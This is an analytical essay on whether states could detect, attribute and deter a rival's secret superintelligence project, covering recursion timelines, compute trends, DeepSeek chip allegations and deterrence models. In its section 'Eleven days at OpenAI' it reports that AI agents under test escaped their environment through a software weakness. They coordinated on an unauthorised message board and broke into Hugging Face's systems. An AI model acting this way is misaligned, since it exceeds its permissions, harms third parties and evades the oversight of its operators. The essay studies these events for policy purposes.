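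Ho thinks this effect is real but does not fully trust its size. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, 100,000 times fewer than the runs they were meant to explain. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain more easily. A government that relied on the formula would therefore take a considerable risk. According to *The Closing Window*, continued progress would eventually make a single consumer graphics chip enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would then no longer work.

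### The DeepSeek surprise

A government can be surprised even by a rival that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek's R1 model showed. The Chinese company released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and R1 performed about as well as o1 on many tests. American technology shares fell sharply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. According to a report quoted in AI Frontiers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, as did many leading American developers.

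DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with American export rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, about eleven times as many. The comparison somewhat favors DeepSeek, since Meta may have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, and the V3 figure leaves out earlier experiments.

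DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At the power use CoreWeave reported for its H100s, that cluster would need about 3 MW, as much as some of the small sites that Joshua Clymer's program missed in satellite images. Watching for large new buildings would not have warned Washington about R1.

DeepSeek's own publications would have given some warning. In May 2024 it published a paper describing an important part of V3's design, a method that reduces the memory a model needs while it is running. In November it released a preview of its reasoning model, R1. In late December, more than three weeks before R1 appeared, it published a technical report on V3 that included the number of chips and hours used in training. Outsiders could have known from these that a Chinese company was close to matching o1 and was using unusually little compute, though not when R1 would be ready or exactly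 how DeepSeek was training it.

R1 supports Arnold's doubts about using chips and datacentres to measure progress. But the evidence those measures missed was public, and too few people in Washington appreciated it. A government hiding a superintelligence bid would publish nothing, so its rival would have to judge its progress more accurately than Washington judged DeepSeek's, and with less evidence. The yearly gains in efficiency alone should have made R1 less surprising. Ho writes that if compute requirements fall severalfold each year, it is not very mysterious that a follower got close to o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other companies' models.

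### Adding up the time

Better methods also reduce the warning a government gets. Building a new datacentre may reveal a rival's project a year or more in advance, but if the rival can use existing datacentres, the first sign may come only after the research has sped up.

The time a government has to spare is:

warning time − (time to collect evidence + time to analyse it + time to decide + time to act)

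Suppose intelligence officers need four weeks to confirm the first sign with a second source, and analysts then need six weeks to establish that AI systems are running the rival's research. Leaders spend three weeks deciding and consulting allies, and the sabotage takes another three. The whole response takes 16 weeks. If the first sign arrives four weeks after the recursion begins, the response takes until week 20, and whether that is soon enough depends almost entirely on how long the recursion lasts.

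| Length of recursion | Warning time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | None | None |
| 3 months | 9 weeks | 7 weeks too late |
| 6 months | 22 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 48 weeks | 32 weeks |

These response times are invented, but governments have taken longer over simpler cases. In 2007 Israel raided al-Kibar, a single building that could not be moved, almost five months after showing American officials photographs from inside it.

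A government could save time by preparing its sabotage and agreeing in advance what would trigger it. If that cut the last two steps to a week in total, the response would take 11 weeks, which is still too long for a three-month recursion. To save much more, the government would have to act on less evidence. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the rival can be stopped until the last day. A developer whose AI had become very good at cyberdefence might be impossible to stop some weeks earlier.

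### How long a recursion might take

Published estimates range from minutes, hours or days (Bostrom's fast takeoff) to days or weeks (Abecassis) to months or years (Hendrycks and Khoja, based on most projections). In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) give a year as an example of dangerously rapid improvement. In their scenario, AI agents become able to cause tens of millions of deaths with little compute and help from only a handful of people. They add that this may never happen.

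Some of these figures measure different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an older forecast by Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Davidson starts counting long before AI research is fully automated, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja start at that point, so his four years could include a recursion of only a few months. A government that waited for the recursion to begin would get only those months of warning.

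The length of the warning depends largely on whether AI systems can keep improving their own software without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if they can, extremely dangerous abilities might emerge suddenly, and safeguards that had been adequate could quickly become insufficient. Economists frame this question in terms of the returns to research, r. Each time total research effort doubles, software efficiency multiplies by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough research effort to produce the next, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

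Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks two corrections are needed. Most estimates use the old threefold figure for yearly progress, and a higher figure would raise r. They also ignore the part of past progress that came from using more compute, and accounting for it would lower r. He leans against an extreme explosion but puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year at about 15%. At that rate, a project that needed 100,000 chips could do the same work with one chip a year later.

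Ho's reason for doubt, if correct, would help a state that declares a red line. If developers cannot improve their software quickly without much larger training runs, a rival will have to keep adding chips, and new purchases or buildings might reveal its project.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), thinks China would notice an American recursion in time, partly because he expects it to be slowest at the start, while a company is still handing its research over to AI systems. Like Hendrycks, he also assumes that Chinese spies could get inside American companies. He adds that China might not need to attack if its developers stayed close behind, perhaps by stealing American models during the recursion.

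His argument relies on the early stages being recognisable, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt. In its mathematical model, AI research becomes self-amplifying when the feedback from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of further discoveries. This can happen before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, so a government watching only the pace might attack too early or wait too long.

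If the model is right, several companies sharing their improvements could also set off the process together, even if none could alone. In that case, a red line against a single rival's project would have no obvious target.

### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

In 2026, American developers published more about their use of AI in research than a foreign government could have expected. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's engineers had gone from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic first released its coding tool.

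In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These two results are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the company would finish in 74% of the time:

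1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

That is a gain of about a third. On the same assumptions, the pace would double only when Claude did half the work, and it would rise tenfold at 90%. A company could therefore report large increases in automation for some time with little effect on its speed, then accelerate sharply over the last few steps. A government reassured by the early figures would be most likely to be surprised at the end.

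OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI's target date for its next goal, an automated AI researcher, is March 2028.

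Other researchers doubt that such figures mean recursive self-improvement is close. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists to forecast whether AI capabilities, which have grown quickly for five years, are about to grow faster (METR, 2026). They judge that the feedback from AI into AI research is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

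Cunningham and Shetty (2026) also explain why counting tasks may mislead. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot may collect a large share of the crop without helping much with the apples at the top. An index like Anthropic's could similarly rise as Claude takes over the easier parts of the research.

METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. From interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that each further 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from a highly tuned version. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate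 exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Newer models may do better, and the contest is much narrower than a frontier laboratory's work, but the test measured results, whereas the companies' figures mostly measure AI use.

### What a rival could have learned anyway

Without these disclosures, a foreign government could still have tested the models the companies sold. To estimate how soon such tests would reveal an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress and looked for it in the resulting benchmark scores. With realistic amounts of noise, their method detected the change after two to three months. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so they recommend treating a detection only as a reason to investigate further.

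When applied to real scores, the method showed that progress sped up 1.95-fold around April 2024. This was below the twofold threshold, so it would not have triggered an alarm.

In the table above, a government that sees the first sign of a six-month recursion after three months has 13 weeks left to respond and needs 16. The method also works only if the rival releases its best models, and a company may have little reason to do so during a recursion. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a company could earn money from weaker models and keep its best ones for research. It might also fear theft, competition or intervention by its own government if it released them.

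Clymer and colleagues suggest that insiders could track the amount of code that agents write, the length of the tasks they can complete, and how useful staff find them. They also propose a simple test, under which AI has automated most of a company's research if the company would lose more by giving up its agents than by dismissing half its researchers and software engineers. The company's managers could probably make a good guess at whether it meets this test. A foreign government would need the company's internal records or the help of one of its managers. In April 2025 even the American and British AI safety institutes had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used only internally.

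Staff have so far been one of the best potential intelligence sources, but automation could change that. The forum post points out that a company could assign its secret work to a few researchers directing thousands of AI agents, move the other employees to unrelated projects, and use AI to monitor everyone's computers. Agents cannot meet a foreign spy in person, and the company can erase their memories. Overall, the post considers a secret recursion somewhat unlikely but plausible.

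People might also ignore a warning from an insider. If an employee announced that recursive self-improvement had started, many would dismiss it as hype, because AI companies and their staff often make dramatic claims. One commenter thought an informant would need proof, such as records of the AI doing research by itself or a large amount of internal correspondence. Another suggested that a company could arrange a series of false leaks so that nobody believed the real one.

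Ordinary business records might be harder to disguise. A chart in OpenAI's September report showed that its median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that spending rose steeply in late July and guessed that staff had first received GPT-6 Astra then. OpenAI began to release the model in early September. A foreign intelligence service with access to the company's internal bills could have drawn the same conclusion about a month before the public did. It could not have learned from the bills whether research was going faster, since the researchers might have been paying for agents that achieved as little as those in METR's contest.

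## Whose project it is

A government that detects a superintelligence project still has to decide whom to warn. The location of a nuclear site usually settles this, but with an AI project the government needs to know who operates the hardware, who controls the model, whether a government backs the work, and what the work is for. The answers can point to different countries. A Chinese start-up might rent chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company and use them to improve a model that an American company had given away, without any government knowing.

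### Who operates the hardware

One company may own a datacentre, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may rent them. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report for Unemployment Labs by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, cites the Wall Street Journal on about 36,000 Blackwells, Nvidia's successors to the H100, going into Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Satellites would show a Malaysian datacentre. Its operator would know which customer was paying but probably not what the customer was computing, and other customers might be using the same building. If Washington sabotaged the datacentre to stop a Chinese project, Malaysia would suffer much of the damage.

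Resale also hides who is using the chips, because a chipmaker's records list only the first buyer and an intelligence service has to trace every later sale itself.

### Who controls the model

Controlling a model means deciding how to train it further, who gets a copy and when to switch it off. A developer that keeps its model private has this control until somebody steals the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives most of it up, because anyone can download and change them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts such models, used an open Chinese model to help end an attack on its systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. An observer who had identified the model as Chinese would not have learned from that who was using it.

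Technical methods are better at tracing a model's ancestry than at showing who controls it. *SeedPrints*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a way to identify a model's lineage from the lasting biases that its random starting values leave in its predictions. An investigator who got hold of a secret model might be able to show that it descended from one published by Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. But the project could still be run by Moonshot, a Chinese ministry or a laboratory in Europe.

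### Whether a government stands behind it

Private companies run most of the leading AI laboratories in the United States and China. A government may have ordered a company's project, known about it and let it continue, or known nothing. If warned, a government that knew nothing might stop the project itself, whereas one that had ordered it would only learn that its rival had found it. A government might claim ignorance in any of these cases, since doing so carries little risk.

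Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's conduct counts as a state's if, for example, the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government's tolerance of a company's project would not normally be enough. A frightened rival may not care about the distinction, because a government that did not order a project could still take it over once it succeeded.

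Signs of state involvement can also be ambiguous. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that US authorities suspect a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, of spying for Beijing. If they are right, Beijing had a source in the company, but that would not show that Beijing decided where the company's chips went.

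### What the work is for

A state organisation can buy advanced chips without trying to build superintelligence. The New York Times found that more than a dozen Chinese state organisations, some with military ties, had bought banned chips, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Researchers used them for work on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. Washington had good reason to object, but none of this work required an AI better than humans at nearly everything. A private company with no military customers could be much closer to building one.

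Purpose can also change after the analysts have reported, as in Abecassis's example of breakout, so evidence about purpose goes out of date faster than evidence about who owns a building.

### The DeepSeek allegation

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's datacentre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official also said DeepSeek had probably distilled leading American models, but would not say how Washington knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

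Nobody named in The Telegraph India's story, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, confirmed or flatly denied the claim. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. China's embassy in Washington criticised American export controls in general, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that the official predicted DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips and say it had used Huawei's. The prediction may have been good intelligence, but it also made the allegation harder to test. If DeepSeek credited Huawei, that would fit the prediction, and if it admitted using Blackwells, that would prove the charge.

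Two months earlier, the technology news site The Information had reported a possible route for the chips, citing six people. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, they said that dealers had shipped Blackwell servers legally to datacentres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. The dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, misled customs officials and reassembled them in China. Nvidia called the account unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to look into any credible tip, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

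DeepSeek released the model, V4, on 24 April. Huawei said its chips were used for some of the training. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether the export ban covered them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of 4,000 popular models that May, found that DeepSeek's own documents did not mention training on Huawei chips.

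### A fingerprint in the weights

Technical evidence that outsiders could check appeared on 12 November, when DePue published his analysis. It works as follows.

1. Before training, software fills a new model with random numbers, which it generates from a single starting number called a seed.
2. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores it has. The Blackwell types in question have 148 or 152.
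3. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost untouched.
4. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

With so many combinations, chance should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of six Chinese models, including two versions of V4, was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers for the smaller version of V4, 445 of them exactly, but an H100 could not.

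The evidence is strong but narrow. DeepSeek could have created the model on one kind of chip and trained it on another, though DePue thinks it more likely that it used Blackwells for both. He also makes clear that no one can tell from the numbers where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Renting Blackwells abroad did not appear to be illegal when he published, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), though Washington moved to restrict such access four days later.

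| What the official said in February | Public evidence by mid-November |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained its new model on Blackwells | Strong evidence that it created V4 on them, which makes training on them likely |
| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | None |
| This could be a breach of export rules | Anonymous sources described smuggling, but DeepSeek could also have rented chips abroad |
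| DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips | DePue found signs of them in the published weights |
| DeepSeek would claim to have used Huawei chips | Huawei claimed some of the training, and DeepSeek's documents did not mention it |

The smuggling account fits the smaller version of V4 better than the larger one. The Information's sources described dealers moving servers with eight chips each. The smaller version's fingerprint matches a type of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in such servers, but the larger version's matches a type that Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72, which would be harder to take apart and smuggle. DeepSeek may have used two supply routes or rented some of the hardware, but the fingerprints alone are not enough to tell.

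Neither the official nor DePue claimed that Beijing had ordered the project. Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at Joe Biden's National Security Council, said that companies willing to break export controls could not be trusted to keep American chips from the Chinese military. He may be right about future sales, but his argument is not evidence that V4, which DeepSeek published for anyone to use, was a military project.

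### Eleven days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had no direct internet access at first, but they found a previously unknown weakness in software that the test environment used to fetch code packages. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates of the attack, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the dates on which OpenAI worked out what had happened.

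- 9 July: The agents take the first action that investigators later recovered.
- 11 July: They enter Hugging Face's production systems.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it. OpenAI gets in touch to ask whether it has been affected.
- 19 July: OpenAI finds that its agents attacked the package software and starts cancelling the credentials they took.
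- 20 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some of its credentials too. Hugging Face says it already has, and OpenAI realises that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI therefore took 11 days from the first recovered action to learn that it was responsible, and by then the attack had been over for a week. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese ministry, and Beijing had asked Washington on 16 July whether an American company was behind the attack. American officials would have asked OpenAI, which would probably have answered honestly that it knew of no such attack. Four days later that answer would have proved wrong, and Beijing might have concluded that it had been lied to.

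Spies inside OpenAI might have known sooner, but they could easily have misread what they saw. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a hacking test, but a foreign analyst who saw hundreds of them coordinating a break-in might well have assumed that a person had ordered it. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to judge a project's purpose from a company's internal messages, but once agents write most of those messages, they may reveal a plan that no human chose.

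OpenAI also held most of the evidence about intent. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's own report said the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The outside investigation contradicted the early belief that only one or two agents were involved, but a suspicious government would notice that OpenAI, itself the suspect, had chosen the dates the inquiry covered.

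Other details took longer to establish. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its earlier statements about third parties. The maintainers of ExploitGym, a testing tool, had played no part, and somebody still unidentified had set up an outside system that the agents used, according to Dubach.

The case also shows that attribution can be quick when the victim and the operator talk. OpenAI recognised the attack because it asked Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. By mid-November, Washington and Beijing still had no working channel for this kind of exchange.

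### Proof for a leader and proof for allies

A president can ask an intelligence chief in private who the source is, whether the source has been right before and what else might explain the report, and intelligence officers can answer. To persuade allies, or the public in a third country whose datacentre might be attacked, a government has to show evidence or ask people to trust it. If it showed an intercepted message, the rival would learn which account or device was compromised and secure it. The declaring state would then lose its view of the project just when it needed to know whether the warning had worked.

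The official who accused DeepSeek gave a conclusion without evidence. This protected the source but left Washington's critics no way to check the claim. A government can also brief a few trusted allies in private. That may be enough to get their help with sanctions, but not to convince a country that suspects the accuser of wanting to hold back a competitor.

Independent evidence avoids the problem. DePue used only weights that the Chinese companies had published, so he had no source to expose, and he released his code. Still, he published more than eight months after the official's accusation. According to Soha, unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but both companies compete with DeepSeek. No outside group had fully repeated his tests on physical chips by mid-November.

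The method would help little against a secret project, because it needs the model's weights, which a government hiding the project would not publish. Now that the method is public, developers can probably overwrite the numbers that identify the chip before releasing a model. Someone might even plant numbers that point to the wrong chip.

### Whether sabotage needs an author

Identifying a saboteur may be as hard as identifying a project's owner. Wildeford and Delaney count clear attribution among seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, since a country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at. They think AI will weaken this, because it could imitate another country's coding style, and they ask whom a victim should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their view, although that swarm turned out to have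 an operator. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping projects early rather than on retaliation, so a threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

A simple calculation supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Suppose a rival values superintelligence at 100 and an attempt costs 10. If s is the chance that sabotage will stop the project, the rival should give up when:

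(1 − s) × 100 < 10

It should therefore give up if s is above 90%, whoever the saboteur is. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would succeed so reliably. A developer can rebuild a wrecked datacentre or move its training run elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that the only penalty is a failed project. Rehman and colleagues object that giving up is about as bad for a rival as being sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer partly by pointing to their escalation ladder. For the ladder to work, the rival has to understand what would make the attacks stop and believe that worse will follow if it continues. It also needs a fairly good idea of who is behind the attacks, though not proof that would persuade a court.

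The rival must also recognise sabotage when it happens. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion datacentre for six months to a year, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Gladstone also expected Chinese suppliers to delay replacement parts if Beijing thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Many of these parts already had waiting lists of several years, so an American company might blame the market for the delay. The delay would slow the project, but it would not deter anyone who didn't realise it was deliberate.

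The number of possible saboteurs also matters. If only China could have carried out an attack on an American laboratory, Washington would not need forensic proof to know that China was sending a message. If Russia, a criminal group or another company's runaway AI agents could also have done it, Washington might retaliate against the wrong country. A third state might sabotage an American project hoping China would be blamed.

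Wildeford and Delaney's objections are not fully consistent. They also argue that the United States could deter sabotage by threatening massive retaliation, but that threat is weak if Washington cannot tell who attacked. Poor attribution would therefore make a hidden cyberattack safer for China and China's threat to launch one more believable. This does not apply to a missile strike, because everyone would know who had launched it.

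Hendrycks and Khoja's claim concerns only who carried out the sabotage. The state that declares the red line still has to know whose project it is sabotaging. Sabotaging a datacentre in Malaysia as a warning to Beijing will not change Chinese policy if the datacentre's customer was a company Beijing had never heard of.

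## How sure a state must be before it acts

Analysts will rarely be able to tell a president that a rival is certainly trying to build superintelligence. They may say that it probably is, or only that something looks odd. The government then has to decide whether to act on that, and the rival has to guess long beforehand what the government would decide. Simple models can show how strong the evidence must be to justify acting, though nobody knows the true values of their inputs.

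### When the threat works

Suppose a rival runs a large civilian AI programme and is considering turning it into a bid for superintelligence. The bid would be worth G to the rival. The declaring state has threatened a penalty that would impose a loss of K on the rival. Because its evidence is imperfect, the declaring state would punish a real bid with probability d and an innocent programme with probability f.

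If the rival bids, it can expect G − d × K. If it holds back, it can expect −f × K, because it may suffer the penalty anyway. The threat therefore deters it when:

(d − f) × K > G

If the declaring state would punish 80% of real bids and 10% of innocent programmes, the rival's loss from the penalty has to be more than about 1.4 times what it would gain from a bid. If poor intelligence changes those rates to 40% and 30%, the loss has to be more than 10 times the gain. If the state punished innocent programmes as often as real bids, no penalty would be enough.

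The standard economic theory of criminal courts also treats convicting an innocent person as equivalent to acquitting a guilty one, because both weaken deterrence equally (Rizzolli and Stanca 2012). *Better that X% guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* explains that acquitting the guilty makes crime safer, while convicting the innocent makes honesty less rewarding.

A d of 0.8 is hard to reach. Analysts have to notice the bid and identify who is behind it, and leaders have to carry out the penalty. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, d is only about 0.73. Detection can also be much less reliable than that. After signing the treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly employed about 40,000 people to develop them, and Western intelligence underestimated the programme roughly tenfold until defectors described it.

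It's also hard to find a penalty 1.4 times as large as the value of world dominance. In MIRI's analysis, Abecassis doubts that sabotaging AI projects would hurt a rival enough, and thinks a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both without stopping either. Leaders who dislike risk might still give up a project that would probably fail, even if the expected payoff favoured trying, while leaders who feared losing the race might continue even if it didn't.

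The formula treats the gain from a bid as certain, which makes deterrence look harder than it is. If the penalty also stopped half the bids it was applied to, it would need to be only about 0.9 times the gain with the good intelligence, but still 8 times the gain with the poor intelligence.

It also leaves out what the rival expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose the rival values dominance at 100 and being dominated at −100, and thinks there is an even chance that the declaring state will build superintelligence first. Success is then worth 150 more to the rival than restraint, and the penalty needed with good intelligence rises from 143 to 214. The declaring state would therefore need a smaller threat if it could show that it was not trying to build superintelligence itself.

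Finally, the rival in the formula has only two choices. A real government could also avoid activities that look suspicious or let inspectors in, and fear of a false alarm might lead it to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for this effect, expecting the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections.

### Why most alarms could be false

A threat can deter well even if it is mostly carried out against innocent programmes. Suppose analysts look for one sign, such as a developer no longer releasing its best models, that appears in 80% of bids and 10% of innocent programmes. They think any large programme has a 5% chance of being a bid.

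Among 1,000 such programmes, 50 would be bids and 950 innocent. The sign would appear in 40 of the bids and 95 of the innocent programmes, so the chance that a programme showing it is a bid is:

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Suppose there is a second sign, such as armed guards arriving at the developer's main datacentre, that is as reliable as the first and independent of it. Both signs would appear in 32 of the bids and about 10 of the innocent programmes, so the chance that a programme showing both is a bid rises to about 77%.

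The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 5%. The two signs together would raise a starting figure of 1% only to 39%, but would raise one of 20% to 94%. Friedman (2019) writes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method can reliably predict wars or recessions. One error he lists is the 2003 overestimate of the chances that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has observed a superintelligence bid, so analysts have no past cases from which to estimate a starting figure.

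If deterrence worked, few rivals would try to build superintelligence, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The declaring state can choose how much evidence to wait for. The table compares three rules for the example above, assuming that the signs are independent and that the state always acts when its rule is met.

| The state acts when it sees | Bids punished (d) | Innocent programmes punished (f) | Penalty must exceed | Chance that a punished programme was a bid |
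|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 96% | 19% | 1.3 G | 21% |
| The unreleased models | 80% | 10% | 1.4 G | 30% |
| Both signs | 64% | 1% | 1.6 G | 77% |

Waiting for both signs cuts the number of innocent programmes punished from 95 to about 10, and requires only a slightly heavier penalty. Most governments would probably think that worthwhile. Acting on either sign alone is better by the formula, but only because the formula leaves out the harm a mistake does to the declaring state, such as retaliation, angry allies, or a rival that hides its next project better.

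A state can demand too much evidence before it acts. If it waited for a third sign of the same quality, a punished programme would be a bid 96% of the time, but the state would leave almost half of all bids unpunished, and the penalty would have to be nearly twice the gain to deter them. Baliga et al. (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, similarly find that a defender can weaken deterrence by pursuing too much certainty. They find that detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can also weaken it. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* explains that discovering many such attacks makes a government more reluctant to retaliate, because it worries more about hitting the wrong country. A state that found more AI projects running on rented chips in third countries might react similarly, although these arguments concern attacks that have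 already happened.

### Signs with a common cause

The 77% depends on the signs being independent, meaning that innocent programmes with one sign are no more likely than others to have the other. But a company that fears theft by its competitors might both keep its best models private and hire guards. If half of the innocent programmes with unreleased models also had guards, and 90% of the bids did, seeing both signs would raise the chance of a bid only to 43%. If the signs always appeared together, the chance would stay at 30%.

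Indicators of a superintelligence project are rarely independent, because any large AI programme produces most of them. A company preparing a popular chatbot buys chips, builds datacentres, uses more electricity and recruits researchers. An analyst who counts these as four separate warnings has learned only that the company is expanding.

Reports that seem to confirm each other can also share a source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up. If two intelligence services had both repeated his story, the second report would have added no evidence.

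Analysts learn more from two pieces of evidence when the innocent explanations for them differ. A cloud business might explain both a new cooling plant and a large order for chips. An engineer's message about automated research might be a boast, but a growing cloud business does not make such a boast much more likely. The cooling plant and the message together are therefore stronger evidence of a superintelligence project than the cooling plant and the chip order.

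### Attacking without a sign

In the examples above, the declaring state acts only when it has seen something. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain why a state might attack without conclusive evidence. In their model, a rival decides whether to make a military investment that would shift the balance of power. The other state might not detect the investment, but it can start a preventive war before the shift takes effect.

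If a rival's investment is perfectly visible, peace prevails, because the rival knows that investing would provoke a war. If the rival can hide the investment, it may be tempted to shift the balance of power before the other state can respond. The other state knows this and may strike first.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a bid costs the rival 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The declaring state detects 60% of bids and never gets a false alarm. An attack always stops a bid and does no other damage.

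1. If the state attacks only after seeing a sign, a bid has a 40% chance of success. It is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so the rival bids.
2. If the state always attacks, the rival has no reason to bid, and then the state has no reason to attack.
3. Neither course can last, so each side has to be unpredictable. The state must attack often enough, even without a sign, that a bid only just fails to pay. If a is the chance of such an attack, 0.4 × (1 − a) × 100 = 10, which makes a 75%.

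The declaring state would thus attack three times out of four when it had seen nothing. If superintelligence were worth 1,000 to the rival, the state would attack 97.5% of the time. If it attacked only when it saw a sign of a bid, it would need better detection to deter the rival as the feared shift of power grew. It would have to detect more than 90% of bids if superintelligence were worth 100 to the rival, and more than 99% if it were worth 1,000.

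The same applies to the declaring state, which gains by attacking if the chance of a bid, multiplied by the loss it would suffer from one, is greater than the loss from attacking. If domination by a rival would be 100 times worse than an attack, any chance of a bid above 1% is enough. In the earlier example, analysts who looked for unreleased models and found none would still put the chance of a bid at 1.2%, so a government that feared domination this much would attack even though the search had found nothing.

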